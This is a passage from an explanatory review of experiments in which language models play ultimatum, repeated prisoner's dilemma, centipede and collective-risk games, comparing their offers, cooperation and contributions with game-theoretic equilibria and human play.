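A generous offer can be the best choice for a selfish proposer who expects the responder to refuse low ones. If *x* is the share offered and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the responder accepts it, the proposer earns (1 − *x*) × *F*(*x*) of the money on average. Suppose half of all responders refuse 20% but everyone accepts 50%. Offering 20% then earns the proposer 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% on average, while offering 50% earns 50%. An offer of 40% or 50% therefore does not prove that the proposer is kind or reasons poorly.

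Offers above half are much harder to defend in this way. A proposer who offers 68% keeps only 32%, even if every responder accepts. An even split earns more than that on average if at least 65% of responders accept it. Compared with an offer of 92%, an even split earns more if at least 17% accept. The models' own answers as responders also give no reason to expect an even split to be refused that often. When Llama 3.2 3B played for itself against another AI, with $10 to divide, it offered about 70% but would have accepted about 14%.

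Judging by their explanations, many models made the mistake of treating refusal as the main danger, and gave up more and more money to avoid it. Mistral, advising a person, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make a deal as likely as possible. This maximises *F*(*x*) but ignores the factor (1 − *x*). Araujo and Uhlig call such offers an "altruistic mode". They suspect that it comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they didn't test this.

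Some explanations also misused game theory, for instance by appealing to tit-for-tat in a game with one round. Araujo and Uhlig include the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium among these errors. But any split is a Nash equilibrium outcome if the responder plans to refuse anything less, so the claim can be correct even though the generous split isn't subgame perfect.

To estimate how much money the proposers lost, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people refuse anything below 25%, and that an AI responder's minimum equals the proposing model's own average minimum. A proposer playing with a person can then keep at most 75%. A proposer who offers an even split loses a third of that, and one who offers 24% loses all of it because the person refuses. Among models playing for themselves with another AI, the loss ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 3.3 70B.

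With a human responder, GPT-5 mini lost about 60% because its offers averaged roughly 18% and often fell below the minimum the responder was assumed to accept. Gemma lost everything when it advised one person playing with another, because it recommended offering almost nothing. These offers are the closest to the subgame-perfect one, but they would earn little from people who refuse low offers.

Some of these estimates are unreliable. GPT-5 mini had an estimated loss of 96% when it advised a person playing with an AI. Its offers in that case averaged about 0.7%, just below its average minimum acceptable offer of about 0.8%, so the calculation treats nearly all of them as refused. The average is a poor cut-off because a few high answers can raise it above what the model would usually accept.

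### The last of ten rounds

The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simpler test, since defecting earns more there whatever the partner does. The models in Affonso's study played games with a known length of ten rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
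| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Three Claude models cooperated in more than half of their last rounds, and two of them cooperated at least as often as in round 9. The exception among the Claude models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dropped to 32%. The hope of future cooperation can't justify cooperating in the last round, because no rounds follow. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction.

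Defecting isn't the dominant strategy in some of the games included in these rates. But the frontier models played against up to thirteen scripted partners in each of four prisoner's dilemmas and far fewer in the other games, so the other games probably don't explain a rate of 57%.

Only GPT-5 Nano's record fits subgame perfection, which requires defection in all ten rounds. This isn't evidence that GPT-5 Nano reasoned backwards through ten steps, because a model that treats every round as a separate one-round game, or that defects by default, would produce the same record.

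Gemini 3 Pro defected in every last round but cooperated in more than half of the earlier ones, so it took at most the first step of backward induction. This can still be rational. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that self-interested players may cooperate for most of a game with a known end if they are unsure whether their partner is also self-interested. The table shows why, using ten rounds of the running game.

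| Strategy | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat in all ten rounds | 20 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, then defect in round 10 | 21 | 9 |
| Defect in all ten rounds | 12 | 10 |

Compared with constant defection, the middle strategy gains 9 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat and loses 1 if the partner always defects. It is therefore better when the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is above 1 in 10, or 1 in *n* for a game of *n* rounds. In the full model, a much smaller chance can be enough in a long game. A self-interested partner also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting early reveals their self-interest and loses them the other player's cooperation.

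Affonso links Gemini's pattern to this model, which fits it well. Many of the scripted partners did reward cooperation, so a player who expected this would have been right. But the record can't show that Gemini expected it, because a simple habit of defecting in the last round would produce the same pattern.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round, and it behaved similarly in a different game. In the market simulation by Yao and colleagues, two sellers had settled on a profitable output of 3.75 units each before one raised its output to 4.5 in round 9. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25 units, the most profitable reply to 4.5.

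*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that some older models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, also stopped cooperating in the final rounds of a ten-round game among three agents.

Teo found the opposite with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a public goods game, the models cooperated less when the prompt specified a fixed end than when it gave only a probability of continuing. But they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that language models recall a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and do not work backwards from its end. This may be true of Qwen 2.5, but merely recognising that a game has a fixed end would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro switched in round 10 in particular.

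### The centipede game

A longer test of backward induction is the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave eight models a six-step version in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. The pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 with each pass. A player who chooses to take gets 75% of the pot and ends the game.

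| Step | Who decides | A's payoff if the player takes | B's payoff if the player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

At step 6, B can take 180. If B passes, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and equal shares in the "fair-end" version. An equal share is worth less to B than 180, so B should take in both versions. That would leave A with 60, so A should take 150 at step 5. That would leave B with 50, so B should take 120 at step 4. The same reasoning continues back to step 1, where A takes 30 and leaves B with 10. This is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and it is not Pareto efficient, because both players would get more if the game ended at any step from 3 to 6.

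Saponara and colleagues turned reasoning off and read each model's probability of choosing to take at each of the six steps, including steps the model would never reach by its own play. This properly tests subgame perfection, which ordinary play can't do when a game ends early.

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 Nano took at almost every step. GPT-5.4 always took from the third step on. The slightly older GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, and in the zero-end game it became likely to take only in the second half. Trust in the other player can explain GPT-5.1's earlier passes in the fair-end game, but not its pass at step 6, which gave up money after the other player's last decision.

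Some of the models that played closest to the equilibrium usually failed a comprehension test of the game, which Saponara and colleagues took from an earlier experiment with people. Most models passed more than 97% of the time, but Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini passed less than 23% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 Nano took at almost every step, but given their test results, this is weak evidence of backward induction.

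The researchers mainly wanted to know whether information about a person's social attitude makes models play more like people. They used *social value orientation*, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's gains. Participants make six choices about dividing points between themselves and someone else, and the average allocations determine a score that ranges from competitive to altruistic. The prompt showed a model one participant's six choices and score, and told it either to act accordingly or to predict what that participant would do. The researchers did this for 56 profiles and weighted the answers by how common each profile was among the people in the earlier experiment.

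This brought the models closer to human play. The average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human rate fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. More prosocial profiles generally made models less likely to take, except at the last step of the zero-end game, where they made taking slightly more likely. This is sensible, since passing there leaves both players with nothing.

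Many models still imitated people poorly. In the zero-end game, even with the profiles, six of the eight models were further from the human results than a player who flips a coin at every step. GPT-5.4 Mini matched the human results best in the fair-end game, although it had failed the comprehension test. So a model can reproduce how people play without being able to answer questions about the rules.

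### When the players don't know the end

Backward induction requires the players to know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier failure to account for this. They had seven models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange promises. The first version of the paper compared the models' cooperation with the subgame-perfect prediction of constant defection, although the models didn't know which round was last.

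Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison after checking the prompts and transcripts. Every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the models never learned this. The prompt gave the number of the current round and nothing about when the game would end. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. That would be a striking departure from backward induction if the models had known that round 15 was the last, but since they didn't, steady cooperation can be part of an equilibrium.

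They also found that they had computed another benchmark for the wrong game. In a bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The first version of the benchmark gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34%, based on payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. With the correct payoffs, a player with a low number should bluff two-thirds of the time. A model that bluffed 34% of the time would have seemed to play perfectly while bluffing about half as often as it should.

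A third error affected the moves themselves. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before answering, and the harness silently replaced the missing answers with fixed actions. This invalidated the published results for one model, Kimi K2. A fixed action can easily look like a strategy, especially in a game where the benchmark is to repeat one action every round.

### People who don't reason backwards

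Even when the benchmark applies, departing from it need not be a failure, because people also depart from it and often gain by doing so. The comparison data for the centipede study come from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), in which 164 people played the zero-end game and 162 played the fair-end game, twice each and for real money. Most people passed at least once. Zero-end games usually ended at the second or third step, while fair-end games tended to end very early or at the final equal split.

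Experience moved people further from the equilibrium in the fair-end game. The share of games that ended at the first step fell from 30% to 15% the second time people played, and 42% of participants passed more often, compared with 20% who passed less often. Scores on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers did not predict how people played, so they didn't seem to pass because they hadn't thought hard enough. People with a more prosocial orientation tended to reach later steps.

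Passing can also earn more for a player who cares only about money. Player A gets 30 by taking at step 1. If A passes and plans to take at step 3, A gets 20 if B takes at step 2 and 90 if B passes. Passing therefore earns more on average if the probability that B takes is below 6/7, or about 86%. In the experiment, 36% of games ended at step 2 when neither player was prosocial, and about 20% when at least one was. Even after excluding games that A had already ended, B took far less often than 86% of the time. Against such partners, a player who follows backward induction and takes at step 1 earns less on average than one who passes.

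In the ultimatum game, responders benefit from a threat that is not credible in theory. People do refuse low offers, so proposers have a reason to make better ones. A defender of subgame perfection can answer that these responders care about more than money. If turning down an insulting offer is worth more than $1 to them, refusing it is subgame perfect, and the mistake is to treat the dollars as the whole payoff. The same defence works for a model that cooperates in the last round, but only if there is independent evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

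Passing at the final step is the hardest choice to justify financially, because B has nothing more to gain from A. Yet about 15% of people in the fair-end game tried to reach the equal split both times. A player B who reaches it gives up the 180 units that taking would have earned, but still finishes with at least 120, compared with 10 in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

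## Conditional cooperation and fixed habits of cooperating

Two players can cooperate at the same rate for different reasons. If a partner cooperates in half of all rounds, a player who copies the partner's last move will cooperate about half the time, and so will a player who ignores the partner and tosses a coin. If the partner always cooperates, the copier will cooperate every time, while the coin-tosser will still cooperate about half the time.

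Two probabilities distinguish these players. A player cooperates with probability *c* after its partner cooperates and with probability *d* after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share *r* of rounds, the player's cooperation rate after the first round is *cr* + *d*(1 − *r*). Tit-for-tat has *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, the coin-tosser has *c* = *d* = ½, and an unconditional cooperator has *c* = *d* = 1. The larger the gap between *c* and *d*, the more a player's cooperation depends on its partner.

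Self-play often leaves *d* unmeasured. If a model starts by cooperating and always cooperates after its partner does, two copies of it never defect, so their games don't show how the model responds to defection. Experiments that use only one level of risk have a similar problem. A group that gives up half its money to avert a likely disaster may be responding to the risk, or it may give up the same amount at any level of risk. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by varying the risk.

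Repetition and reputation, two of the remedies that Tewolde and colleagues test, give selfish agents a reason to cooperate only if others treat cooperators better than defectors, which agents with a fixed habit of cooperating don't do.

### Responses to a partner's last move

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) was an early attempt to measure these responses. The researchers had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with partners that cooperated at random, and varied the probability of cooperation from 0 to 1. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do and rarely retaliated if the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the partner always cooperated.

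A partner that moves at random neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection, so defecting earns more in every round. The goal stated in the prompt was to earn the most points in the long run, and Llama 3 played best by that standard. These models are long outdated, but the experiment shows that a model can be forgiving without playing well.

Affonso calculated *c* and *d* for much newer models and sorted them into four types. The table gives examples of each.

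| Type | Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated (*c*) | Cooperates after partner defected (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Unconditional defector | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
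| | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

None of these models cooperates unconditionally. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in the study, at 71.5%, but that rate depends heavily on its partners. If Opus responds only to the last move, these probabilities imply that over ten rounds it would cooperate about 94% of the time with a partner that always cooperates and 14% of the time with one that always defects.

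Affonso's distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is less convincing. It is based on the Gemini models almost never cooperating right after a defection, which resembles grim trigger, but tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ in what they do once the partner cooperates again, and neither *c* nor *d* isolates that situation. Fontana and colleagues' measure of forgiveness is better suited to this because it accounts for how often a player keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation. Affonso also classifies GPT-4.1 as a reciprocator, even though it cooperates after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

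Gemini 3 Pro never cooperates in the last of ten rounds, which also explains its lower *c* more simply than a grudge does. Even if it repaid cooperation in every earlier round, its *c* would be only about 89%.

Partners would gain little by defecting to exploit Llama 3.3 70B, a risk Affonso warns of because the model cooperates more after a defection. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a partner that always defected would earn about 1.4 points a round from Llama, because Llama would still defect 78% of the time. The same partner could earn about 1.9 points a round by always cooperating with Opus.

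### Five models after each kind of round

Pal and colleagues tested the same Llama model and got the opposite result. They asked about each possible outcome of the previous round separately, which also took the model's own last move into account. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got 0. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in 50 trials per situation when the prompt named no goal.

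| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, played much like Claude, except that it cooperated only about half the time after exploiting its partner.

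Here Llama cooperated almost every time after its partner had cooperated and much less often after a defection. Pal and colleagues showed the model only the previous round and asked for a single letter, while Affonso showed the full history, announced the number of rounds and averaged over ten different games. The label "anti-reciprocator" therefore describes how Llama played in one experiment and may not be a lasting property of the model.

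The table also shows why a single value of *d* can mislead. After its partner defected, Claude always defected if it had cooperated in that round and always cooperated if it had also defected. Game theorists call this strategy Forgiver. A player using it responds to exploitation by defecting once and then offers to cooperate again.

Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the partner gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. That averages 3 points a round, the same as the partner would get from steady cooperation, so in an endless game the partner gains nothing by defecting. If the game can end, defecting scores more than cooperating, because the partner gets the 5 points first and the game may stop before the next 1. Two players who both use Forgiver are then no longer in a Nash equilibrium.

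These differences disappeared when the five models played one another. Every model cooperated in every round with every partner, including copies of itself, when told that the game would last at least ten rounds. They did the same when told that it would last exactly ten, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round. GPT-4o, which never forgives, and Claude, which forgives after one round, played identically because neither met a defection before the last round.

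### Longer games and costlier cooperation

A selfish player should also consider how likely the game is to continue. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability *w*, and the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3/*w* points on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + (1 − *w*)/*w*. Cooperating earns at least as much when *w* is at most ½.

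Pal and colleagues told the models that *w* was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. As *w* rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. GPT-4o's cooperation rose and fell without a clear pattern, and Claude's and Llama's did not change.

A model can be right to keep the same strategy when the chance of the game ending changes. Llama played grim trigger at all four probabilities, and it is an equilibrium at each of them, while Claude played Forgiver, which is not an equilibrium at any of them. But Llama had switched to grim trigger from a more generous strategy at a 1% chance of ending, which hardly changed the incentives. Mentioning the probability seems to have affected Llama's choice more than the size of the probability did.

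The researchers then varied the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 points, while the partner's gain stayed at 10. Higher costs made most models less cooperative, as theory suggests. GPT-5 went from Forgiver to almost constant defection, and Gemini and GPT-4o moved to versions of grim trigger. Claude kept playing Forgiver until the cost reached 10, where the player loses as much as the partner gains, and then switched to tit-for-tat.

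Claude's inflexible strategy was nevertheless the most successful. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five models' strategies would score against one another in 15 versions of the game, and Claude's came first in 12. All five strategies usually begin by cooperating and reciprocate cooperation, so Claude's forgiveness rarely lowered its score. Its strategy would have done worse if one of the others had always defected.

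### A tournament with 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with a much more varied field of 240 programs, including the original entries to Axelrod's tournaments and many later strategies. Games either lasted exactly 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did as well as or better than the best programs. Like tit-for-tat, they cooperated first, retaliated and forgave.

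The tournament is weak evidence about particular models because the main text doesn't name them. Its measures of success are also hard to interpret. The paper counts wins and the models' growing lead over their partners, but a player builds a lead in the prisoner's dilemma only by exploiting its partner more often than its partner exploits it. Tit-for-tat never finishes a match ahead of its partner. It won Axelrod's tournaments by earning many points in close or tied matches.

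The researchers also changed the partner's strategy mid-game to see how quickly players adapted. The paper's introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than people, but its table contradicts this, with the best model recovering in 3.7 rounds and ten human participants in 5.4. Recovery, meaning a return to the earlier cooperation rate, is also a doubtful goal, since a sensible player should stop cooperating if its partner switches permanently to defection.

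### Generous and extortionate partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more careful test, in which models played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas with two kinds of scripted partner. The generous partner rewarded cooperation and left many defections unpunished. The extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to make cooperating with it worthwhile, while taking the larger share of the gains. The researchers also told the model that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, they showed it a picture of the partner's face with an expression that was neutral or matched a cooperative or competitive attitude.

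Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. A fixed habit of cooperating can't produce a gap that large. Reputation had a smaller effect, with 61.9% cooperation when the partner's reputation was good and 41.5% when it was bad. Facial expressions had no overall effect on these newer models, though Gemini 3 still responded to them slightly. All three older models in the study (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) responded to them to some extent.

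Newer models rely more on the partner's strategy than older ones only in the Gemini family, although the paper concludes this about newer models in general. The effect of strategy, measured as a share of the variation in cooperation not due to the other factors, rose from 0.32 to 0.86 for Gemini, but barely changed for Claude (0.957 to 0.954) and fell slightly for GPT (0.72 to 0.69). The figure for people was only 0.18, partly because people differ more from one another than runs of the same model do.

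A model can respond to its partner's moves without choosing the best response. In a long game, the victim of an extortionate strategy earns the most by always cooperating, although the extortionist earns even more. The models mostly defected, which limited their exploitation but earned them fewer points than cooperating would have. Defecting may be wise against a partner that can learn from it, but these partners were scripted.

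The same study gave the models a harmony game, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they expected their partner to defect and tried to match it. The newer models cooperated every time, whatever the partner's strategy, reputation or expression. They therefore distinguished a game in which cooperation should depend on the partner from one in which it shouldn't. However, the researchers ran the harmony game only once per model in each condition.

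Small open models are less consistent in adapting their cooperation to their partner. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. A score of 0 means the model cooperated equally often with both, and 1 means it always cooperated with generous partners and never with extortionate ones. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B scored 0.53, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, and Olmo-3-7B-Think scored only 0.02. Two models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, averaged −0.03.

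In its written reasoning, Qwen sometimes calculated the expected payoff of a single round and concluded that defecting was better, as it always is when only one round counts. This seems to be one cause of its mistakes. When the researchers added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total, Qwen's score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The reminder did not help Llama.

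### A game where the right contribution depends on risk

Most of these experiments vary the partner but not the stakes, which are easy to vary in the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round, which the researchers call the fair share.

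Whether the group should aim for the target depends on *p*:

| Probability of loss | Everyone keeps everything | Everyone pays the fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 20 |

The group does best on average by paying nothing when the risk is below one half and by bringing the pool to exactly 120 when the risk is above one half.

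If nobody else pays, one player can't reach the target and should pay nothing, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to pay nothing at any risk *p* below 1. If the other five pay their fair share, the sixth can pay 20 and keep 20, or pay nothing and expect 40 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is one half or more, paying is at least as good, so reaching the target is also an equilibrium and the players face a coordination problem. When *p* is below one half, there is no dilemma, because paying is worse for both the individual and the group.

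People do take the risk into account. In the original experiment with these rules, published in 2008, human groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

### The same payment at every risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five production models in groups of six copies, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The table shows how much of 40 units the average player contributed, how often groups reached the target, and how much players could expect to keep across all risk levels.

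| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid on average at 10% and 90% risk | Target reached | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 5.0 |

Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen contributed roughly the fair share at every positive risk level, with little difference between low and high risk. Grok contributed nearly everything it had. Every model except GPT also contributed at zero risk, when missing the target had no consequences.

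A group that chose correctly at each risk level would average 25.5 units per player, and one that never paid would average 20. Gemini's groups, which almost always paid the exact fair share, also averaged 20. Across this range of risks, always cooperating was worth no more than never cooperating, because it gained as much at high risk as it lost at low risk. The other four models did worse than if they had never paid.

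Qwen and Grok lost the most. Members of Qwen's groups typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. They missed the target by one round of payments, so their contributions were wasted and they still faced the lottery. Grok's groups reached the target early and kept paying.

Risk aversion could explain the steady payments at positive risks, since a risk-averse player may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40 and a 10% chance of nothing. Economists often represent such a player by valuing an amount *m* at *m*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and grows with risk aversion. At a 10% risk, paying the fair share is the better choice when γ is at least about 0.85, which is strong but not absurd risk aversion.

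But caution can't explain contributing at zero risk, because the choice is then between a certain 20 and a certain 40. Concern for others can't explain it either, because the contributions disappear without helping anyone.

The models also didn't always act on what they could work out. In separate calls, the researchers asked which plan had the higher average payoff: paying the fair share and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer when the risk changed, but in the game they paid about the same at low and high risk.

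### Scripted partners and mixed groups

To see whether the models responded to other players, Huynh and colleagues placed each one with five scripted partners who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or followed the group's average. The group can't reach the target if the partners pay nothing, and if they always pay 4, they are certain to reach it by the end of round six without the model's help. In both cases the model should pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best plan was to pay the fair share.

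This doesn't mean that they ignored their partners, because a model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably contribute for a few rounds while it learns what they do. A better test is how much it contributes once no further contribution can change the outcome. The table gives these wasted contributions in units per game.

| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 4 |
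|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok continued. An agent following a fixed rule of "always pay 2" would not have stopped. Some of Qwen's and Grok's wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed every past contribution but not the total in the pool.

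Across the three kinds of partner that always pay a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok paid. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%. For a player who always made the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation. In this game, then, most of the models cooperated conditionally, adjusting what they paid to the type of partner but hardly at all to the risk.

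Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini copies contributed exactly their fair share, so the group fell short when Qwen did not contribute in the last round. Claude and Grok usually contributed more than necessary, so their groups could make up for Qwen's shortfall. Grok's extra contributions also encouraged free-riding. In groups with five copies of Grok, GPT contributed only 10.5 units, and Claude and Gemini also contributed less than their fair share.

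### Which model selection favours

If users switch to whichever model earns more, the most cooperative model need not spread. All players in a group face the same pool and the same lottery, so a player who contributes less than another earns more, even if its low contribution made the group miss the target. The exception is when missing the target makes catastrophe certain, which leaves everyone with nothing. If the group meets the target, the difference between two players' payoffs equals the difference between their contributions. If it misses, the expected difference is 1 − *p* times as large.

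Huynh and colleagues simulated this process with the payoffs from their games. Agents compared earnings and tended to copy the model of a better-paid agent. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

In a population of 30, agents played in randomly formed groups and also compared themselves with agents from other groups, so a model that caused its own group to fail could now fall behind. At moderate and high risk, selection favoured Gemini, and the switch to Gemini happened with as few as seven or eight agents. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations. These winners depend on which models are available to copy and on how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings, so they are not a general ranking.

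### Habit or wording

Huynh and colleagues call the nearly constant payments a "default", which leaves their cause open. The models may have learned a habit of paying an equal share, or they may have been following the prompt. The basic prompt calls the pool a "climate account", says that contributions "must" reach 120, describes the loss as a disaster and twice hints at paying 2 per round, but it never states the player's goal. A model could reasonably read it as an instruction to save the climate.

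The researchers tested several parts of this explanation. Removing the two hints did not reduce any model's payments, and Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Qwen had apparently used the hints to judge how much was enough. In a separate version, the researchers replaced the loaded words and wrote that the outcome "depends on" reaching a threshold. Then they added an opening paragraph to tell the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average payments.

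| Model | Zero risk, neutral words | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, the lack of a stated goal affected payments much more than the loaded words did. Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped paying when given a selfish goal, so at zero risk they were not following a rule that ignores incentives. Without a stated goal, they had probably assumed that the experimenter wanted the group to reach the target. The neutral prompt still allowed that assumption because it kept the hints and described a threshold that had no effect on anyone's money. No version at zero risk removed both the hints and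 the loaded words.

The wording is a weaker explanation at a 10% risk. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units when told to care only about their own cash, although a group that paid nothing would have averaged 36 each. Their payments depended on whether there was a risk, but not on how large it was. Strong risk aversion would produce this pattern, and so would a habit of paying an equal share whenever there is something to lose. Only GPT clearly moved from low payments at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

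Grok's behaviour fits the habit explanation better in one respect, because giving it a selfish goal hardly changed what it did, even at zero risk. But Grok wasn't following a stable rule, since rewording the game's rules while keeping the loaded words and hints cut its average payment from 35.1 to 20.6 units.

The answer format may also have encouraged fixed habits. The prompt told the models to output only their decision, and the versions of Qwen and Grok in the experiment had no reasoning mode. De Melo and colleagues found that newer models that could reason and had to explain each choice responded to payoffs much more sensibly, though they used a different and more familiar game.

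Adding one sentence to the prompt can also replace conditional cooperation with unconditional behavior. When Pal and colleagues added "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five of their models switched to defecting almost constantly. With "Be a saint", four of the five always cooperated, even after a partner had exploited them. Whether a model cooperates conditionally therefore depends partly on the goal in its prompt. Huynh and colleagues tried the selfish goal only in self-play, so their experiments don't show whether Claude and Gemini, given that goal, would also have contributed nothing from the start with partners who made every contribution useless.

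## Rules that make cooperation an equilibrium

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can't control the goals that users put in their agents' prompts, but it sets the rules for how those agents interact. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues study rule changes that can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so that purely selfish players who reason well can end up cooperating. They call such a change a *cooperation mechanism*. It has to leave players free to act as they could before, and it can't add points from outside the game.

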